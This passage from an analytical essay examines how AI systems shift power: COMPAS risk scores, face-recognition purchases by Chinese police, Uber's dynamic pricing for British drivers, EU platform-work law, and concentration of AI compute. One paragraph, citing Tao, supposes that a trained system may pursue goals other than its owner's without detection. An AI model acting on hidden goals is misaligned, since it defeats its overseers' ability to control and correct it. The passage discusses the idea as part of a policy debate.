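Narayanan's best evidence that outcomes depend on more than the software comes from Kentucky. When the state introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An audit of the score alone would have missed this. Anyone who tried to calculate implied weights for the whole state would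 also be misled, because they would attribute the separate decisions of dozens of judges to a single rule.

Narayanan also questions whether anybody really picks the objective. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials rarely agree on their values before they choose a policy, and instead find out what they value by comparing the policies on offer and choosing. An algorithm's goal has to be set in advance, so the choice may go to whoever is most persistent, or to engineers who take whatever is easiest to model. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating donated organs have shifted medical ethics towards saving the most lives or years of life, apparently without much public debate. Somebody's choice of goal affected thousands of patients, though perhaps nobody ever decided that it should.

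He describes a more direct way to measure how much weight people give to a defendant's liberty. Stevenson and Mayson, two legal scholars, asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers suggested that even a short stay in jail is so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. This finding concerns what courts ought to count, which we cannot learn from the implied weights.

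Narayanan goes too far when he calls fairness definitions minimally relevant to how much disparity is acceptable. He regards unequal error rates as a useful warning that a whole system may be discriminatory. He also credits the fairness movement with some improvements, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. The disparity in COMPAS first drew public attention to risk scores.

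### The means of prediction

Kasy turned the question about objective functions into a book, *The Means of Prediction* (2025). In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, which summarizes the book's argument, Kasy (2026) says that when people object to an AI system, they usually object to its goal rather than to its failure to reach that goal. Complaining that a court's risk score lets too many future offenders go free, for example, would leave out the question of whether courts should jail people based on a prediction at all.

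Kasy argues that the people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy choose these goals. Individual rights over data would not change that. Autor (2026), an economist who reviewed the book, explains that a model learns patterns from everybody, so a person who withholds her own data barely affects what it can predict about her. Kasy wants collective control instead. He told the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, that the law should first make anyone who runs an automated decision system disclose its objective. Citizens' councils could then debate the objective and perhaps change it. They would follow the example of Ireland, where 100 randomly chosen people spent a year discussing subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage.

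Autor admires the book but notes that Kasy doesn't fully say whether the argument is about AI or about corporate power in general. COMPAS also makes me doubt the link between resources and goals. A risk score of this kind doesn't need a data centre. It is powerful because courts can jail people, which they could do before they used any software.

Kasy hopes that democratic control will bring algorithms closer to the welfare of society, but this remedy may also disappoint him. Narayanan points out that redistribution is unpopular with the American public, and a randomly chosen council might well prefer a harsher risk score to a gentler one. Kasy could answer that affected people have a right to decide even if they decide badly, but that would defend democracy without showing that it will reduce inequality.

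Kasy also thinks that stories about AI taking over are wrong, because a number that a human picked determines everything an AI system does. Tao (2026) objects in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* that a system trained to pursue a number may learn to do something else, and its owner may not be able to tell, even with full access to its code. So the person who picked the number may not control what the system does. Kasy's question is useful when an algorithm serves its owner at other people's expense, but much less useful if the system stops serving anyone, which is the case many safety researchers fear most.

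### The six questions for COMPAS

1. Who gains control? Whoever chooses what the score predicts and where "high risk" begins. Judges keep the final decision.
2. Over whom? Defendants, and Black defendants more often, since 59% of them score above 4, compared with 35% of white defendants.
3. By what means? The score influences a judge who can take away a defendant's freedom.
4. How much, compared with no AI? Kasy and Abebe compare scores with other scores, never with judges who have none. In Kentucky, risk assessment came with more releases, so the state may have used its power over some defendants less.
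5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? Defendants may find the score hard to challenge, but a judge can override it, and judges sometimes do so for young defendants.
6. Can it be reversed? A court can stop using the program. It cannot give back the days that someone has spent in jail.

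## Face recognition and political protest in China

Face-recognition software can affect people long before an arrest, whereas COMPAS scores people the police have already arrested. The software checks faces on camera against a database of photographs, so police who film a demonstration can find out who was there, and people who expect this may stay at home. It is hard to establish whether the software reduces protest, because governments tend to buy it where they expect unrest.

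In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this question for China, along with how police purchases affect the companies that make the software. Many economists think autocracy is bad for innovation, partly because entrepreneurs fear that the state will take what they build. But if police purchases both protect the regime and help the companies improve their products, autocracy and innovation could strengthen each other.

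### From unrest to purchases

Beraja and colleagues took their data on unrest from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and assigned them to prefectures, the administrative areas below the province. The events include public demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Only about a quarter are protests. Censorship could distort the data, but earlier research suggests that Chinese censors mostly leave news of local unrest alone, and the counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia.

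To identify the purchases, the researchers matched nearly three million government contracts with a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

They then compared each prefecture with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the paper's summary figures, about 18 extra events led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

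Something else might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A local boom, for instance, could cause land disputes and also increase the police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is beyond the control of any police department. They took 18 weather measures, such as rain and wind speed, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest, accounting for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using only the part of unrest that these combinations predicted raised the estimated effect on purchases to between 0.35 and 0.38.

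The higher figure is probably too high. The procedure divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. That is close to the result without the weather, which makes the basic finding more believable but gives little reason to think the true effect is nearly twice as large.

### From purchases to less unrest

The second step is harder, because troubled places buy more software and also tend to stay troubled. Beraja and colleagues got around this by asking whether weather that usually brings people out has less effect where the police already own a lot of software. Leaving out the control variables, their model is

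U = β₁S + β₂W + β₃(W × S)

U is unrest in a prefecture in a given quarter, S is the stock of face-recognition contracts that its police had already signed, and W is how favourable the weather is to unrest. If the software suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative. The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so one standard deviation more software reduced the effect of favourable weather from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. The reduction was more than half when police had bought cameras along with the software. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, perhaps because nobody has time to watch all the footage.

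Face-recognition software bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the possibility that well-run cities buy more technology and also have calmer residents. Past unrest did not change the effect of the weather, and the result was almost the same after the researchers accounted for police hiring.

I would still treat the size of the effect with caution.

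In the simplest version, β₃ is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, though it is significant with some other sets of controls. The purchases are also not random, unlike the weather. A city that buys software after a protest may also arrest the organisers or quietly pay off the people who complained, and the study cannot rule out every such response.

The smaller reaction to the weather shows only that unrest surged less in favourable conditions, not that there was less unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with more cameras and software together had more unrest than others, though this may only mean that troubled places buy more equipment.

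A count of protests also cannot explain why people stayed at home. Police may have arrested the people most likely to protest, or people may have begun to regulate their own behavior, as Foucault would expect.

Even so, this is closer to the subtraction in Dahl's formula than anything in the COMPAS study, since it compares what people did when the police had more of the technology with what they did when the police had less. The study also bears on Hendrycks and colleagues' worry that AI could free rulers from their dependence on willing officials. A year after police departments bought the software, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. That is a small step in the direction Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but the police still need people to do the desk work and send out patrols.

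### What the companies gain

Beraja and colleagues next followed companies before and after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. The researchers also found no sign that competitors without contracts did worse as a result.

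A police contract brings in money and may also give a company access to police data. A company that trains its software on millions of faces from street cameras can apply what it learned to a product for shops. In keeping with this, companies with police contracts also developed more tools for storing and managing data.

They were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a similarly troubled place. This gain is surprisingly large, since only 1% of the companies with such police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. It may be so large because the comparison gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries. The number of products is also an imperfect measure of innovation, and the researchers accept that most were small advances.

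Together, the findings suggest a loop. Unrest leads the police to buy software, which dampens later unrest and helps the companies develop more products, so the police can then buy better software. Beraja and colleagues have evidence for both halves, but they did not test whether the newer software suppressed unrest better than the old. They acknowledge that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and that fear of expropriation could outweigh the benefits to innovation. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) similarly treats China's progress in AI as a trade-off in which surveillance provides data but censorship and control discourage creativity.

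The loop is better evidence for the causal reading of the power claim than the chains that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed, because researchers have measured several of its links. But the loop would give the same state more of the same kind of power, and the study does not address whether that makes a catastrophe more likely.

### The research behind the cameras

Much of the companies' technology comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2025, Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about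 people. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents grew fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* describes the method in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents, then used software to search the rest for a list of surveillance words. They read the documents closely because the field's language can be misleading, as when an "object" in a paper on object detection is often a person.

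With a random sample of 100, the 90% figure should be accurate to within about six percentage points. The fivefold increase is harder to interpret because the whole field was growing quickly, so the share of papers that led to surveillance patents may have risen much less than the number. Some of the patents may also never have become products.

A more serious objection is that software can analyse images of people without spying on them. A self-driving car, for example, has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that such a car still records people without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage as evidence. This is a fair reply, but it moves the problem from the detection software to the people who can obtain the footage.

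Part of the disagreement is about the word "surveillance". In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) contrast a neutral definition, roughly any attention to a person or to facts about them, with a negative one, which involves actual or potential harm, such as coercion or domination. They prefer the negative definition. Nearly all the papers in Kalluri's sample would count as surveillance research in the neutral sense, but that alone is no reason to object to them. To count them in the negative sense, a researcher would have to find out who uses the results and on whom. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 90% figure, which depends on the neutral definition, to condemn the research as surveillance in the negative sense.

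Garcia and Katirai come a little closer to identifying the users. They examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of them. About 30% of those do not publicly disclose the connection. But the 44% figure does not measure how much of the field's work reaches the police, because a large company with one police product counts as much as a company that makes only police products.

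### When accuracy helps the watcher

A bias audit of face recognition would mainly compare how often the software makes mistakes with different groups. Suppose 1,000 members of an ethnic minority hold a peaceful march, and the police have a photograph of each of them. The software recognises 70% of the marchers but would recognise 95% of people from the majority. An auditor reports the gap, and the company improves the software until it recognises 95% of both groups. The software is now fairer by the auditor's measure, but the police can name 950 marchers instead of 700, so 250 more people have reason to be afraid.

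This goes further than Kalluri's warning about equally accurate face recognition, because the minority the audit was meant to protect may be worse off than before.

Greater accuracy can still protect people. When the software matches a face to the wrong person, the police may arrest someone for a crime he didn't commit, and fewer false matches make that less likely. Fewer missed matches help whoever is searching. Most people will want the police to find a murderer, but at the peaceful march, a correct match harms the protester.

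Beraja and colleagues measured how much software the police bought, not how accurate it was, so their study does not test this argument. They mention that Chinese companies held the top four places in an accuracy ranking by a United States government agency, which at least shows that accurate software and political repression can coexist. But if the software prevents protest mainly through fear, its accuracy may matter less, because people who believe the cameras can recognise them will stay away from protests even if the cameras cannot.

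The study's main analysis also leaves out much of the surveillance in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghur minority, because it excludes provincial contracts. Provincial authorities signed almost 40% of the police contracts there. The average effect across Chinese prefectures is therefore weak evidence of how the Uyghurs are treated.

### Police and borders in democracies

The suppliers' half of the loop, in which police contracts help companies develop commercial software, could plausibly work in a democracy. In China, companies gained from these contracts even when there had been little recent unrest, so the gain did not depend on repression. Beraja and colleagues compare this with American military research, which helped to create the internet. According to Nature Asia, the United States and China produce by far the most papers that lead to surveillance patents.

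The political half is less certain. In a democracy, a city council that buys cameras after a riot may be sued or voted out over them, and protesters usually have less to fear from being recognised. But these protections depend on courts and elections, and the cameras would remain if a later government weakened both.

Police in democracies also use face recognition. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites a 2025 British government announcement about live face recognition "to catch high-harm offenders". Garcia and Katirai drew on a 2025 database of police surveillance technology in the United States, which covers 342 companies. They also cite the argument, from research on borders, that surveillance systems can make institutional violence seem normal.

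We cannot learn from an announcement and a list of suppliers whether anyone stayed away from a protest, or avoided a hospital for fear of immigration officers. We should not assume that the effect Beraja and colleagues estimated in China holds in London or Chicago.

### The six questions for face recognition in China

1. Who gains control? Local police and the government they serve. The companies gain sales and probably data, which is mostly power to achieve their own ends.
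2. Over whom? People who might protest or make public demands. The databases also cover millions of people who never would.
3. By what means? The police can identify people and punish them, and the fear of this may be enough.
4. How much, compared with no AI? One standard deviation more software reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. This compares more software with less, not with none.
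5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? It is hard to keep one's face from a street camera, and anyone who protests against the cameras has to do so in front of them.
6. Can it be reversed? The government could switch the system off, but both the police and their suppliers have reasons to keep it. China also could not easily recall the software it has exported.

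## Uber's pay algorithm in Britain

Employers also use software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, which researchers call algorithmic management. Uber's app offers British drivers jobs and sets their pay for each job. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied what happened to drivers after Uber changed how it sets pay. They used records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

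### From a fixed commission to a price for every trip

When Uber came to Britain, the fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip. Uber kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%, and the driver got the rest. In February 2023 Uber announced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer it had apparently extended it to the whole country. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Both depend on the route, the time, how likely either person is to cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

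Uber's take rate is the share of the fare it keeps. If a passenger pays £20 and the driver gets £12, the take rate is 40%. With a 25% commission, the driver would have got £15, or £18 if Uber had raised the fare to £24. Under dynamic pricing, Uber can raise the fare to £24 and still pay the driver £12, which increases its take rate to 50%.

Drivers cannot easily find this out. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024 it began to show each driver an average take rate for the week, but it still does not give the rate for each trip.

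### Getting the records from Uber

In Britain and the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request theirs. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with nothing to link a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They also held a workshop with 15 drivers and decided what to measure partly based on the drivers' complaints about waiting and hidden fares.

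Researchers who audit an algorithm without the company's help usually have to observe it from outside, for instance by collecting users' screenshots. Binns and colleagues used access requests to get the company's own records, including fares that the drivers had never seen. But the company decides what goes into those records. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, the passenger fare field seems to have held some other figure, so there are no take rates for that year. The method is also laborious, because platforms often answer only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers.

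### Before and after

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, leaving out that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's take rate, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's take rate, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour that a driver is on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures cover the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began. They are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct what drivers spend on fuel, insurance and repairs. For the take rate and the amount Uber keeps, the "before" period ends in February 2022.

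Hourly pay can be calculated in two ways because Uber and the courts disagree about when a driver is working. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that working time includes all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber still pays only for the time drivers spend driving to a passenger or carrying one.

Both versions divide the same pay by different numbers of hours, so comparing them shows roughly what share of the drivers' time was paid. That share fell from 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, hourly pay on the tribunal's definition would have fallen to about £21.50 instead of £19.06. So about four fifths of the fall came from extra waiting, and a fifth from lower pay for the time that Uber counts. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement urging governments to protect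 gig workers, reports that workers in several countries also described waiting without pay for 30 to 50% of their hours.

Uber's take rate now varies widely from trip to trip, a change that an average doesn't show. Uber keeps more than half the fare on some trips and pays the driver more than the passenger paid on others. When press reports put its cut as high as 47%, a spokesman said that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had "remained stable for many years". The study's mean take rate of 25% supports his claim, although he was not responding to the study.

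Drivers can receive a smaller share of total fares even when Uber's mean take rate, the average percentage it keeps per trip, stays the same. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. Binns and colleagues use this pattern of higher take rates on higher fares to explain why Uber keeps 38% more per hour than before, although its mean take rate did not rise.

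However, the 38% is a poor measure of the effect of dynamic pricing. According to the paper, Uber's commission was 20% until 2021, so the earlier period, which starts in January 2020, includes a year at the lower rate. The researchers also don't say that they adjusted the figure for inflation, and British prices rose steeply between the two periods.

The researchers also conclude that drivers are worse off when they take more expensive trips, because trips with a high take rate had higher fares and lower pay per minute. This pattern would appear even if pay were unrelated to the fare, because selecting the trips on which Uber kept the largest share tends to select trips with high fares and trips with low pay. To show that expensive trips pay drivers less, the researchers would have to sort the trips by fare.

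### Predictability and inequality

Experienced drivers learn which trips pay well. To find out whether that knowledge had lost its value, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested it on later years. The model used more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

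A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips from 2023. The paper takes this as evidence that dynamic pricing made the old patterns useless. But in the same table, a model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, and one trained on 2017 data did equally well. Neither should have worked if the old patterns had become useless. A score as bad as −54 could also come from a change in how Uber recorded one of the variables. The results are too erratic to show that drivers' experience lost its value for good, though 2023 may well have been a confusing year.

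Models trained and tested on trips from the same recent year predict pay well, with a score of 0.89 for 2024. Someone with the records of hundreds of drivers, such as Uber, can therefore predict pay under the new system fairly well, but a single driver has only her own records.

The evidence on inequality comes from 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years around the change. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but pay fell 8% for this group and 14% for all drivers, so the two calculations may treat inflation differently. After the change, 93 of the 114 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, though the two groups had earned similar amounts before.

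This does not prove that inequality grew. Splitting any group of workers into those whose pay rose and those whose pay fell will tend to show the two groups' pay moving apart, whatever the employer did. Comparing the spread of pay across all 114 drivers before and after the change would have been more informative. The finding that 82% of them earned less is better evidence that something got worse for most drivers.

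### Did dynamic pricing cause the fall in pay?

Dynamic pricing clearly caused the spread in take rates, because Uber used to take the same percentage of every fare. It is much less clear that dynamic pricing caused the other changes. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed at the same time, and that their study design cannot separate these influences.

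The number of drivers is the most serious problem, because most of the fall in pay came from more time spent waiting. Drivers at the workshop blamed a wave of recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 newcomers. If they were right, pay might have fallen just as far under the old commission. Uber would still bear some responsibility because it chose to let the newcomers in, but the cause would be its hiring rather than its pricing algorithm.

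The sample may also exaggerate the damage. The 258 volunteers are a tiny part of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the study used only data that Uber handed over from October 2023 onwards, when dynamic pricing was already in place. Drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to ask for their records. The volunteers were also young, with 58% under 40, compared with 32% in official figures for the private hire trade.

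A better test might be possible if Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London some months before other cities. Researchers could then compare pay in London with pay elsewhere during those months. But Uber has not published the dates, and most of the drivers in the study work in London.

### Pay and bargaining power

Under a fixed commission, drivers had little reason to object when passengers paid more, because they got most of the increase. Now they may get none of it. Drivers cannot check whether this is happening, and if they want to argue for a better rate, they don't know how much money there is to bargain over. According to Binns and colleagues, Colorado has tried to correct this with a law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

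Unpaid waiting also weakens drivers. An employer who pays by the hour loses money on idle staff, so it has a reason not to hire too many. An extra driver waiting in a car costs Uber almost nothing and makes other drivers' refusals less noticeable. A driver who turns down a bad offer expects someone nearby to take it.

Some drivers also suspect that the app sends them less work after they refuse a job. The study does not show whether it does. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered, but accepting more jobs also reduces waiting time, so their hourly pay would be higher even if Uber never punished a refusal.

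Setting pay individually makes it harder for drivers to act together. When everybody gets 75% of the fare, they can all demand 80%. If one driver gets 85% on a trip and another gets 55%, they first have to find out why, and the better-paid driver may prefer to keep quiet. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how drivers behave. The legal scholar Veena Dubal compares this kind of pay to gambling, because workers cannot know what the next job will pay.

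Lower pay does not by itself prove a loss of bargaining power. If taxi drivers jointly own their app and share all the fares, their hourly pay will fall when half their passengers move to a new railway line, but nobody has gained power over them. A platform may also raise pay for a while to draw drivers away from its rivals, and then have more power over those drivers because they have nowhere else to go. The 21 drivers who earned more under dynamic pricing know as little about the passenger's fare as the 93 who earned less.

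A direct way to measure drivers' bargaining power is to see what happens when they refuse an offer. If many of them refuse, Uber may have to raise it, but if Uber can still find a driver within a minute or two without raising it, drivers have little power over the price. A strike tests the same thing on a larger scale. Hourly pay is a weaker substitute for these tests, and the rules about who may see the fare and who bears the cost of waiting are better evidence of who has power over whom.

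### How far this reaches beyond gig work

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

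These totals hide large differences, because a firm that draws up its rota with software counts the same as one that scores the tone of employees' phone calls. The gap between the United States and the four European countries is wider for tools that evaluate workers, at 90% against 35%, and wider still for software that sanctions poor performance. Stan (2026), in *US employers use software to punish workers at sixteen times the European rate*, takes the figures for sanctions from the OECD's longer working paper, which gives 67% for American firms, 4% for the European ones and 1% for Japan. The shorter OECD brief gives only the average for all six countries, 14%, which matches the average of Stan's figures.

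Stan attributes the gap to the law. Regulation is a plausible cause, but the OECD brief also lists the attitudes of firms and workers, and the talks between them, as possible reasons why firms avoid the more intrusive tools. The American answers are also oddly uniform, at about 90% for instruction, monitoring and evaluation. More than three quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools on the list, and some may simply have said yes to most questions.

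Of the managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. An employee who wants to challenge a decision may therefore find that her manager cannot explain it either.

The survey cannot show how common Uber's kind of pay is, because none of the 15 tools it covered sets a price for each job. The closest are tools for setting targets and rewarding good performance. Much of the software is not AI, so a law written for AI would not cover it. The survey supports the claim that software gives many ordinary employers more information about their staff and, in the United States, often a way to punish them. It did not cover whether those employees have also lost bargaining power.

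### The Platform Work Directive and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, including delivery, cleaning, care and translation. It does not apply in Britain, which has left the EU.

Under the directive, the law presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise, regardless of how the worker is classified in the contract. For contracts already in place on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. The European Commission estimates that one in five of the EU's platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed.

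The directive also regulates the software. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can contest a significant decision and demand that a person review it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Human Rights Watch adds that an algorithm may not fire anyone and that a platform may not predict whether a worker will join a union. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further bans on using data about workers' emotions or private conversations and on collecting data when they are not working.

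Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing these rules into national law, the Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Some others had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten had finished consultations or published plans. About a week earlier, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not even published a draft. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

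The rights to information and review would address some of the British drivers' complaints. The presumption of employment may do less about unpaid waiting than it appears to. British drivers won legal status as workers, including a right to the minimum wage, in 2021, but Uber still does not pay them for waiting. Much will depend on how each country defines working time and whether anyone enforces it.

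The directive covers only platforms, so the Commission has planned a Quality Jobs Act that would extend some protections to ordinary workplaces. Its second consultation of employers and unions ran until 28 September 2026. The Brussels Times reports in *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push for 'Quality Jobs Act'* that the ideas included more transparency about automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. The Commission hoped to adopt its proposal in early December, after which the European Parliament and national governments would have to negotiate it.

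Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that information and consultation will not be enough. Unions have traditionally negotiated over pay, hours and targets. If an employer buys software with decisions about these already built in, those decisions begin to look technical, and a manager can say there is nothing to negotiate. The article therefore says the Act should promote collective bargaining over the software's design and any large changes to it. This would address bargaining power more directly than a right to an explanation, because a driver who understands exactly how Uber calculated her £12 can still lack the power to negotiate £15.

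### The six questions for Uber in Britain

1. Who gains control? Uber, which can now set the fare and the driver's pay separately.
2. Over whom? Drivers above all. Passengers also have less idea of where their money goes.
3. By what means? Uber hides the fare, makes each driver a separate offer, and leaves drivers to bear the cost of waiting.
4. How much, compared with no AI? The study cannot say, because it compares two pricing systems that both ran on software. After the change, hourly pay was 14% lower, mostly because of longer waits, and the median take rate was four points higher.
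5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? A driver can refuse a trip or leave Uber, but cannot negotiate the price. A data request may show what the passenger paid, long after the trip.
6. Can it be reversed? Uber could return to a fixed commission whenever it liked. Drivers would need a law, a court or collective pressure to make it do so.

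## Who owns the chips and data centres

Uber's drivers depend on Uber, which in turn depends on companies that own data centres. In 2023 it signed seven-year contracts to move its systems from its own data centres to Google's and Oracle's. AI developers depend even more on such companies, because training and running a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Whoever owns the chips and data centres may be able to decide who gets to build or run an AI system.

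### From the chip factory to the chatbot

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits on chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses those machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips sold outside China. Nvidia designs more of these chips than any other company, while Google and Amazon design their own for their data centres. These rivals all depend on TSMC, so a blockade of Taiwan would disrupt chip supplies to all of them.

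Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the best public figures, which come from the research institute Epoch AI. The industry calls these five companies "hyperscalers" because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI counts each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two.

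Google owns the most AI compute, with around 25% of all that has been sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself, which amounts to nearly a fifth of the total. The other four hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, and Nvidia relies on them for much of its revenue. It has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers. The combined figure is therefore more reliable than any one company's share.

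Most businesses rent computing power from a cloud provider. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and Google had 5 to 10%. These figures cover all kinds of computing, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists only one frontier developer, Elon Musk's xAI, separately as an owner. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share could become much larger within a few years.

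Owning chips is different from using them. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, so only part of its 25% goes into building Google's models. A developer can also benefit from chips it does not control. When a partner sells access to a developer's model from the partner's own data centres, the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that treating these arrangements differently could change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%.

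Sales figures are less reliable. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic looks like the leader. The estimate also excludes consumers, among whom ChatGPT was far more popular than Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

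### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often describe concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the new company has 30%, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal companies score 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American authorities classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

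The three largest shares in Menlo's figures alone give an index of 2,770. Ownership of compute looks less concentrated. If Google has 25% of the world's AI compute, the other four hyperscalers have 46% between them. The index is then between about 1,150 and 1,700, assuming that none of the four is bigger than Google and that many small owners hold the rest. Five companies can therefore own 71% of the world's AI compute without reaching the American threshold.

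That result depends on treating all the world's chips as one market. A start-up cannot rent chips that their owner keeps for its own products, and an American company cannot easily use a data centre in China. The index may therefore greatly overstate how much choice a particular customer has.

The index also doesn't capture control that companies acquire without a merger. If the company with 40% in the example buys 30% of the company with 10%, the index stays at 3,000, although the larger company now receives 30p of every pound of profit the smaller one makes and has less reason to undercut it. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed an extended index for such cases, which adds 0.3 × 40 × 10 = 120 points here if the buyer has no say in how the smaller company is run.

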